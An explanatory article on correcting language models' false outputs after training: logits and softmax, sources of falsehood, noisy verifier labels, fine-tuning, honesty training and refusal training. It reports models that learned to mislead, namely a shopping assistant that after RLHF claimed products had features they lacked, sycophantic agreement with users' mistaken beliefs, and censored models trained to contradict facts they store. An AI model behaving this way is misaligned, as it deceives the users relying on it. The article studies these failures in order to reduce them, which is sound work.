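# Correcting a language model's untruthful outputs after training

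## Why trained models say false things, and where a correction can act

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A program picks a piece, appends it and runs the network again until the answer is complete. These models answer many questions correctly but also produce untruthful output, meaning false statements, whether or not the model internally represents them as false. Retraining a large model from the start to remove a few errors is very expensive, so developers instead train the existing model a little further, alter its probabilities while it writes, or check what it has written.

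Which corrections can work depends on where the falsehood came from. A model that was never trained on a fact needs a different correction from one that was trained on it but also learned a popular myth.

### From logits to an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

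$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one, and they form the model's output distribution. Most answers are several tokens long, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it.

When asked what share of the brain people use, a hypothetical model gives "ten percent" a probability of 0.60, "virtually all of it" 0.30 and "I don't know" 0.10. The first answer is a myth, the second is true, and the third is an abstention, since it asserts nothing about the brain. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each answer as a single unit with one score. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce these probabilities because their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

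A program that always picks the most probable answer will return "ten percent" every time, while one that draws at random from the distribution will return the true answer about three times in ten. A correction can make the true answer the most probable without eliminating the myth. It has to raise the true answer's score by a little over 0.69, which doubles its weight relative to the myth.

The scores depend on the network's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of given target answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward,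 and further training makes high-reward answers more probable. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when *P* and *Q* are identical, and it grows large when *P* gives high probability to answers that are very unlikely under *Q*. A correction that swapped the 0.60 and the 0.30 in the brain example would have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original, using natural logarithms. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes how post-training usually rewards the model for its answers and subtracts a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the starting model.

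### Four sources of false output

Language models repeat some falsehoods because people often write them. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Truthful AI*, using OpenAI's GPT-3, which answered that humans typically use 10% of their brain, that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and that cold weather shows global warming to be a hoax. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, so a model that repeats a common myth is doing well at its training objective, and a bigger model should repeat it at least as well. Scale can help with arithmetic mistakes, because those are failures of prediction. Evans and colleagues called their argument speculative and limited it to language modelling without modifications. Within that limit it has held up well. Post-training does reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai, Nachum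 and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but it is a modification and so falls outside the argument. Models can also learn falsehoods that are not widespread myths. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can become the more probable one simply because the correct fact is rare in the training text or is worded inconsistently there.

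There are also facts the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a missing one from the rest of its training text.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They use the model's own probabilities as a classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/F$, where $F$ is the number of plausible false statements. A model that rarely generated errors would also be good at this sorting task. Hence

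$$g \ge 2c - \frac{V}{F} - \delta$$

Here $g$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $c$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. $V$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ is a calibration gap that ordinary pretraining pushes towards zero. For a birthday absent from the data, the classifier can only guess, so the right-hand side is large. The paper also derives a version that is easier to use, which estimates how many facts were never seen from how many were seen once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

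The bound holds even when the training text contains no errors, but a model could still avoid falsehoods by abstaining and giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring for post-training's failure to teach models to abstain more often. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain points by guessing but cannot lose any.

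A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to just before the answer, then having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. A model might answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

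GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models reasoned before answering, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Between the most and least visited Wikipedia pages, Gemini-3-Pro's storage fell only from 99.5% to 94.5%, while its recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. The test is strict, since one failed question out of four counts as a failure of recall. Developers are also especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so models could well have stored a smaller share of the facts in less prominent material.

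Finally, later training can teach falsehoods. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model act as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a certain feature. The assistant's product data sometimes left the feature blank and sometimes showed that the product lacked it. Before RLHF, the model claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of the blank cases and 11.8% of the negative ones. After RLHF aimed at user satisfaction, those rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers compared these claims with the probabilities the model gave on multiple-choice questions about the same features, and concluded that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

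Shapira and colleagues explain part of how this happens by analyzing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In their analysis, training on a reward increases agreement exactly when, among the answers the earlier model would already give, those that agree have a higher average reward. The average is exponential, so the very highest rewards count the most. If the people comparing answers like agreement, the reward will favor it too. The size of the shift also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the earlier model's probability of agreeing, so training barely changes a model that is almost certain of the truth. For the brain model, facing a user who believes the ten percent claim, $p = 0.60$ if the user's remark has not already shifted it, and the product is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

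Developers may also train models to say false things on purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong. The models often said false things about these subjects but occasionally answered correctly, which indicates that the training left at least some of the knowledge in place.

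### Truthfulness and honesty

The shopping assistant and the birthday guesser both make false statements, but only the assistant seems to have had the correct information available. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. The brain model's usual answer, "ten percent," is untruthful. It is still honest if the model internally represents the claim as true, but not if the model represents it as false and outputs it anyway.

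Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI systems because an evaluator can check a statement against the world, whereas nobody had an agreed way to establish what a model believes. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded for being honest and for stating some useful falsehood can do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

Later research has made some progress in measuring something like belief in models. Researchers usually use a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) and predicts whether the model represents a statement as true. They fit the probe on statements whose truth they know, then apply it to new ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted theirs on 800 true and 800 false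 statements. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 300 in-character answers for each of a series of historical personas. The models took on the personas almost perfectly, but the probe's scores for falsehoods the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

It is less clear what the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such probes failed on simple negations, and *Not One Belief* (2026) cites findings that they transfer poorly between datasets.

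A deeper difficulty with the brain example is that a probe might well score the myth as true if most of the training text about brains repeats it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines why a model trained only to predict text would separate true from false. It proposes that false statements cluster, so a model that detects one falsehood can predict the following text better. In one collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. In the paper's small artificial model, this predictive advantage was enough to produce a clean separation, but "true" there means the answer that occurs most often for a given subject in the training data.

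### Where a correction can act

A correction can act on the finished text, the output distribution or the weights. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) point out in the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* that causes in the data, training and generation can combine to produce a single false answer, so a developer may need more than one kind of correction.

Correcting the finished text leaves the model unchanged. A person or a second program checks "ten percent" against a reliable source and replaces it, or has the model write several answers and keeps the best. The second method can't help if none of those answers is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by drawing 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. On 9% of the questions, a classifier reading the model's activations ranked the true answer above every wrong one,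 although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing among samples with that classifier improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms. A further 40% relative gain was out of reach because the samples didn't include the correct answers.

A correction can also change the probabilities before the program picks a token. It can combine them with those of another model or another prompt, or treat them as a prior and reweight them by evidence about which answers are true (posterior adjustment). In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had a small model with 0.6 billion parameters judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. It answered "yes" to every one, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet when a valid conclusion was compared with an invalid one, the gap between the model's "yes" and "no" logits was wider for the valid one 89% of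 the time. A probe on the activations ranked the valid one higher 96% of the time. Most of the information was therefore still present in the logits, but every gap fell on the "yes" side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81%.

Villuri and colleagues suspect that much of what others call hidden knowledge is of this kind. In freely written answers, they found that ten surface features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier may therefore have relied less on the models' internal states than it seems to. Either way, the true answers missing from 1,000 samples are still missing. A yes-or-no question is the easy case because a correction only has to rebalance two candidates. The brain model is nearly as easy because the true answer already has a probability of 0.30. If a model never learned a birthday,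 the correction has to supply the date from outside.

Changing the weights is the only one of the three approaches that alters the model itself. The correction becomes part of the model and needs no extra machinery when someone asks a question, but the model uses the same weights for every other question, so a change meant for one answer can affect others. In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed fine-tuning on small datasets that reward truthfulness, alongside careful prompting. They expected larger models to acquire a better implicit grasp of evidence, argument and provenance, and hoped that a little training would be enough to make models use it. This approach suits cases where a model repeats a myth or fails to recall a fact, because the truth is already somewhere in the model. They also listed more expensive changes, such as giving textbooks and academic papers more weight in the pretraining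 text.

They also expected the small datasets to have limits. A model fine-tuned on scholarly questions about politics might not stay truthful in an argument on Twitter or on questions about number theory. The method also treats human judgement as ground truth, so a labeller who believes that people use only ten percent of their brains will reinforce that claim in the model.

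## What correction data contain and who decides what is true

Correction data are training examples that tell a model which of its possible answers is true, false, better or worse. Developers write them in several forms. For the question of what share of the brain people use, they could look like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| True statement | People use virtually all of their brain. |
| Question with its correct answer | What share of the brain do people use? Virtually all of it. |
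| False answer with its repair | "Ten percent" becomes "virtually all of it". |
| Ranked pair | "Virtually all of it" is better than "ten percent". |
| Numerical score | "Ten percent" scores 0 out of 1. |
| Abstention | What share of the brain do people use? I don't know. |

Training a model on a bare statement of fact makes that sentence more probable, but the statement doesn't mark the myth as false or connect the fact to a question. Calderon and colleagues found that models often store a fact but fail to recall it when asked directly, so the missing connection can matter.

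A question paired with its correct answer shows the model what to say but doesn't identify the errors. Suppose training on this pair raises the true answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.60 and leaves the other two answers' scores, and so their six-to-one ratio, unchanged. The myth's probability then falls from 0.60 to about 0.34, and that of "I don't know" falls by the same factor, from 0.10 to about 0.06.

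A false answer paired with its correction identifies the error. However, a model trained on such pairs may learn only to fix faulty drafts it is given, and still make the same errors in its own drafts. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) introduces VELI5, a dataset of such pairs with 17,522 items based on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Forum users wrote half of the answers, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The researchers' automatic system for checking and rewriting text produced the corrections.

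Preference training uses ranked pairs of answers. The ranking shows only which answer is better, so "ten percent" can be ranked above "five percent" when both are false. A score of 0 marks "ten percent" as wrong but doesn't give the right answer, so the model has to find it itself. A model that never learned the answer might never find it.

An abstention contains no fact. Unlike the other forms, it can be a good target for one model and a bad target for another. "I don't know" suits a model that never learned the answer, but teaching it to the brain model would suppress a true answer that already has a probability of 0.30.

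### Where the truth label comes from

Someone or something has to decide which answer is true before any of these examples can exist. People miss many errors when they check long answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical experts or fact-checkers then reviewed passages where the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. An individual annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors that the reviewers confirmed, while GPT-5 had caught 71–80%. The comparison is biased in GPT-5's favor, because the passages sent to reviewers were selected partly from its own flags. The reviewers were also an imperfect standard, since two medical experts reviewing the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

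Experts also mislabel claims, but they can be more accurate when they judge disputes over existing labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to label claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they compared the evidence for an existing label with the evidence an AI verifier offered against it.

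A labeller can check claims against a reference text such as an encyclopedia, but the text can contradict itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and confirmed that 23, or 3.3%, conflicted with another Wikipedia fact. The true rate is probably higher, because their search tool can miss conflicts. They also estimated that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia, would have got the opposite label if the annotator had opened a different article.

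Some claims have no clear label even when they can be checked against a source document. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 fact-checking examples and found that 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous, for instance because the document was incomplete or the verdict depended on rounding.

Automatic verifiers are programs that compare an answer with a reference, and many are themselves language models. They are cheap enough to use on millions of answers, but small changes in their setup can greatly affect their accuracy. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), changing the prompt and the way a program read GPT-4o's replies raised the model's agreement with the correct labels on long factual answers from 63% to 78%.

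*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a simple model of what a verifier's mistakes do to training. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier gives. If it accepts false answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects true ones at a rate $\rho^-$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. If it accepts 20% of false answers and rejects 30% of true ones, true answers receive 0.7 on average and false answers 0.2. The gap is 0.5, so the training signal is half as strong as with a perfect verifier. If the two error rates add up to more than 100%, training rewards false answers more than true ones.

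The formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is true. A verifier whose reference repeats the myth breaks this assumption. It may be accurate on average, but on this question it rewards the false answer, "ten percent", every time.

The remaining source is the model's own confidence, which developers can estimate from its output probabilities or with a truth probe. This method needs little outside information and can show which facts the model has learned, but it can't identify a myth that the model represents as true.

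### Training a model on what it already represents as true

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares some of these sources. The researchers fine-tuned three open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each, from Mistral, Meta and Google, to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training texts came from Wikipedia or from the model being trained, which wrote ten answers to each prompt. Language models split each text into individual claims, a filter removed some of them, and another model merged the rest into a paragraph. If the filter removed every claim, the training text became a refusal.

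The external filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, a small verifier model, found support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal filter kept a claim if a truth probe predicted that the claim was supported. Wikipedia texts needed no external filtering because the researchers assumed they were correct. The researchers kept the number of claims per training text equal across these conditions because the length of an answer affects its accuracy.

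MiniCheck then graded the fine-tuned models' answers about new people, works and terms. Factuality is the share of claims with support, detail is the average number of claims in an answer that isn't an abstention, and the abstention rate is the share of answers that are refusals. These are the results for the Mistral model on biographies:

| Training data | Factuality | Detail | Abstention rate |
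|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, random filter | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own answers with the internal filter gave the highest factuality for all three models in all three domains, beating the external filter by 0.1 to about 8 percentage points. This is surprising because the internally filtered texts were less accurate. About 14% of the claims in Mistral's internally filtered training biographies had no support in Wikipedia, while the externally filtered ones contained no unsupported claims by definition. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia texts contain facts the model hasn't learned, and that training on such facts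 makes it more likely to produce claims without any basis.

Much of the improvement came from the model making fewer claims. Before fine-tuning, the Mistral model made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them supported. After the best fine-tuning, it made 10 or 11, roughly 8 of them supported, and it refused to answer 29% of the time. The training removed nearly all the unsupported claims, but also more than half of the supported ones. Even the random filter, which did not take truth into account, produced about half of the gain in factuality.

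The claims also became vaguer. For George Washington, the internal filter kept "He was taught the classics" and dropped his birthplace, while the external filter did the reverse. Two people rated 100 biographies from the best Mistral model for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95. One biography that scored 0 read "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

The researchers fitted the internal filter's probe to MiniCheck's labels for a separate set of people, works and terms, so Wikipedia and an external verifier still defined what counted as true. That makes it hard to call the filter the model's own beliefs. MiniCheck also graded the results, and it agreed with human labels on only 83% of biography claims in a separate test.

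The advantage of the internal filter disappeared on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The Mistral model scored 71.0% with its own internally filtered answers and 72.9% with externally filtered ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training on the correct answers from the dataset reduced the model's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%.

Training in one domain usually improved factuality in the others. For the Mistral model trained on its own internally filtered answers, factuality on biographies rose from 29.6% to 68.6% with training on plots and to 56.8% with training on medical terms. On plots, it rose from 13.6% to 59.7% with training on biographies and to 54.1% with training on medical terms. On medical terms, it rose from 34.6% to 53.6% with training on biographies and to 52.0% with training on plots. Training in the tested domain itself raised Mistral's factuality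 further in each case. Meta's Llama 2 was less consistent. After training on medical terms, its factuality on plots fell from 47.4% to 46.4% with the internal filter and to 38.2% with the external one.

### How a wrong label becomes a new error

When a verifier rejects a true claim, the correction process treats that claim as an error. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, traced this claim by claim in a system that rewrites text without training any model. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease without reference documents. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared the general medical ones with five passages from European guidelines. If the smaller model rejected a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times.

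The researchers ran 160 questions three times under each of four ways of retrieving passages, for 1,920 runs. They audited all 606 claims that the verifier had rejected on the first pass. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines. Of the rest, 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

Many of these were the same claim repeated across runs, and grouping them left 160 distinct claims. The verifier had rejected 75 of these although they agreed with the guidelines. The system rewrote 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors and weakened another 17. GPT-5.4 was instructed to fix whatever the verifier rejected, and changing the substance of a correct claim is likely to make it wrong. The same process could change "virtually all of it" to "ten percent".

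After the last rewrite, the verifier still rejected 76 claims. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors. Corrections had introduced 17 of the errors (35%), and another 26 were original errors that the rewriting had failed to remove.

The system still did more good than harm, since it started with 284 real errors among the rejected claims and ended with 49. Those 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, but this figure leaves out errors that the verifier accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five wrong, and the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong.

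The count of wrongly rejected claims is less certain. The doctor confirmed the labels for real errors, but the paper describes no such check on the 235 claims labelled as verifier mistakes. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, also rejected 113 of them. The verifier and GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistakes, or the audit may have been too lenient.

Since this system doesn't change any weights, a bad rewrite affects only one answer. If a developer trained a model on the original answers paired with the rewrites as corrections, some pairs would teach it to replace true statements with false ones. VELI5 has this risk because an automatic checker produced its corrections.

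Label errors carry over into trained models. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a dataset of medical risk scores that its creators had labelled with the help of GPT-4. They found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. They then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small model, rewarding answers that matched the label. One copy was trained on the original labels and the other on labels recomputed by a newer model.

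Both copies began at 28% accuracy on 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves. The faulty original labels raised accuracy to 38.4%, and the recomputed labels raised it to 51.9%. The researchers had chosen these 50 cases because the two sets of labels disagreed most on them. On a broader set of 887 cases, graded with the recomputed labels, the gap between the copies was 8.7 percentage points.

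Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong labels reduce accuracy, although some earlier studies had suggested that reinforcement learning tolerates them well. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one influential mathematics dataset were right. After they removed those, training on wrong labels alone gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean ones. They also found and corrected errors in 62% of a sample of 600 database queries written by people, and models trained on the uncorrected queries were 5–12% less accurate.

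The wrong mathematics labels were a model's mistaken answers. The model in training already tended to make these mistakes, so it earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong labels and explored fewer alternatives. If the labels in the brain example repeated the myth, the same would happen to that model, because it already favors "ten percent".

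## Supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes a target answer more probable by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for a single target is

$$L = -\log p_{\text{target}}$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Let $y_i$ be 1 for the target answer and 0 for every other answer. The gradient of the loss on the logits is then the predicted probability minus the target:

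$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Each training step moves the logits a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient. Suppose a developer corrects the brain model with the target "virtually all of it". The gradient is 0.60 for "ten percent", 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 for the target and 0.10 for "I don't know". A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, changes them from 1.79, 1.10 and 0 to 1.19, 1.80 and −0.10. The probabilities go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09.

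The true answer is now the most probable. The myth's probability has fallen more than the abstention's, because a wrong answer's logit falls in proportion to its probability. A second step would raise the true answer's probability only to 0.74, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches the target.

The loss on a target with several tokens is the sum of the losses on each token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that during training the model usually predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens, whereas in use it continues from whatever it has already written. Training on "virtually all of it" therefore gives the model practice at continuing after "virtually", but none at recovering after it has written "ten".

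A real training step changes shared weights rather than one question's logits, so it also moves the answers to other questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximate formula for how a step of size $\eta$ on question $x$ changes the output distribution $\pi$ for another question $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

$G$ is the gradient from above, the prediction minus the target. $K$ measures how much the two questions depend on the same weights, and it is near zero if they depend on different ones. $A$ subtracts the average change, because only differences between logits affect the predicted probabilities.

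Suppose the brain model is asked how much of an iceberg floats above the water, and it gives the same three answers the same probabilities. This time "ten percent" is approximately correct. If $K$ passes on half of each logit change, the correction about brains lowers the probability of the right answer about icebergs from 0.60 to 0.46 and raises the probability of "virtually all of it" from 0.30 to 0.44. The same overlap is useful when the second question is a rewording of the first. When it makes the model get facts wrong that it used to get right, this is called factual forgetting.

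### Changing a fact or changing its use

The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it can fall because the model has stored a new fact or because the model has started to use one it already had.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock distinguished between these possibilities by comparing models' answers with truth probes on their activations. The test used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In all six base models, which had only been pretrained, the probe separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. Some of the models' own answers were far worse, with a d′ (a measure of how well a judge tells two classes apart) of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When a true statement was compared with a false one, OLMo 2 leaned more towards "True" for the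 true one about 71% of the time, and Apertus about 27% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were about 99% and 100%.

The base models seem to have ignored the word "not". In both models, a probe fitted on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if it registered only whether a city and a country belong together. After fine-tuning, a probe fitted in the same way ranked them correctly. In two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, the ranking of negated statements was already perfect, and post-training made it slightly worse in OLMo 3.

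Fine-tuning made little difference on affirmative statements about assorted facts. OLMo 2 ranked about 90% of pairs correctly both before and after, and the probe on the base model reached only about 94%. The training helped where the model's answers were much less accurate than its internal representations, and here that gap was small.

Laubrock also tested how much training data such a change needs, this time with the task of judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The training data for the OLMo 2 base model were 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts labelled by authorship. With correct labels, the model ranked new news texts almost perfectly, while with random labels it scored about 54%. The model trained on correct labels also scored about 94% on segments of newspaper articles and 84% on textbook summaries, but only about 34% on short chat messages. That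 is worse than guessing, because the features that distinguish AI-written news don't distinguish AI-written chat. About two thousand labelled texts were enough to change the model's answers, but the change could be in the wrong direction on texts unlike the training data.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for where Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B store facts. The researchers ran a model on a true statement and a similar false one, then copied the activation of one token at one layer from the first run into the second. If this moved the output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the activation at that token and layer carried some of the fact. In Llama, the maps of these locations before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, while the reverse often failed.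 Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

Post-training also preserved the representation of truth. Truth probes fitted on the Llama base model classified the post-trained models' activations about as accurately as probes fitted on those models, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. By contrast, post-training largely created a new direction in activation space for refusing harmful requests. Removing this direction from the final Llama model reduced its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the corresponding direction found in the base model left them at 95%.

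The two studies agree that post-training leaves most stored knowledge in place. However, Du and colleagues tested their truth probes only on six sets of affirmative statements, so they could not have detected the change in negation that Laubrock found. Laubrock's results also make it harder to separate a fact from its use. When Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, those at the statement's tokens accounted for 82% of the repair at layer 12 of 32. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 processed a negated statement, before the model began to answer. In Apertus, activations at the statement's tokens never accounted for more than 23% of the repair, and most of it appeared at the tokens after the statement.

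### Honesty fine-tuning

Censored models are an especially clear case of untruthfulness, because they have learned to withhold or contradict facts stored in their weights. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Some examples paired instructions that encouraged deception with an honest answer. In others, the assistant had already deceived the user, and the target response was a confession.

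They then asked each model 90 questions about the censored subjects, ten times each. A fact counted as revealed if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have had them already. Censored models could also recognize many of their own falsehoods. When asked to judge their answers as if another model had written them, they did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these subjects.

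The training may not have taught honesty, since fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses, also made the answers more truthful, though by less. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further training of almost any kind may undo some of the censorship. However, training on the same questions with responses from DeepSeek made the models less honest. None of the methods the researchers tried eliminated false answers.

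### Training a model to decline

If a model never learned a fact, such as Kalai's birthday, the developer can make "I don't know" the target answer. To choose the questions, developers often test the model first and assign a refusal to each question it answers wrongly.

The arithmetic is the same as before, and it doesn't depend on which answers are true. On the brain question, one step of size 1 towards "I don't know" raises the probability of abstaining from 0.10 to 0.31. It lowers the probability of the myth from 0.60 to 0.41, but also that of the true answer from 0.30 to 0.28. The training can carry over to the right new questions only if the questions the model gets wrong have something in common that it can detect.

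In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that only some LLMs do. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences with facts from Wikidata, a public database, and it got 3,506 right. They sorted the false completions by how strongly each depended on the subject of the sentence, which they measured by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and recording how far the output distribution shifted. They called a falsehood associated if the shift was larger than for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. There were 1,406 associated falsehoods and 7,381 unassociated ones. For example, the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is associated. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in training text. The guess that a little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is unassociated.

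Researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated falsehoods and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On test questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated falsehoods but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to tell associated falsehoods from correct answers. Using associated falsehoods as the refusal examples didn't solve the problem, because the model then refused only 33% of the test questions that had produced associated falsehoods and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

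Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how the model produces each answer. With an unassociated falsehood, little information about the subject reaches the end of the sentence, and the activations there are similar across questions. An associated falsehood comes from the same recall process as a correct answer, and their activations overlap. A probe on the last token's activations ranked correct answers and unassociated falsehoods in the right order 93% of the time, compared with 69% for correct answers and associated falsehoods. The researchers acknowledge that part of the similarity follows from how they sorted the answers, but they also found it in other parts of the network.

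These figures seem to conflict with Laubrock's near-perfect probes, but the difference may come from the statements tested. Unlike Obama and Chicago, Bokaro and China have no particular connection in the training text, so a probe can classify that pairing as false without detecting much about truth.

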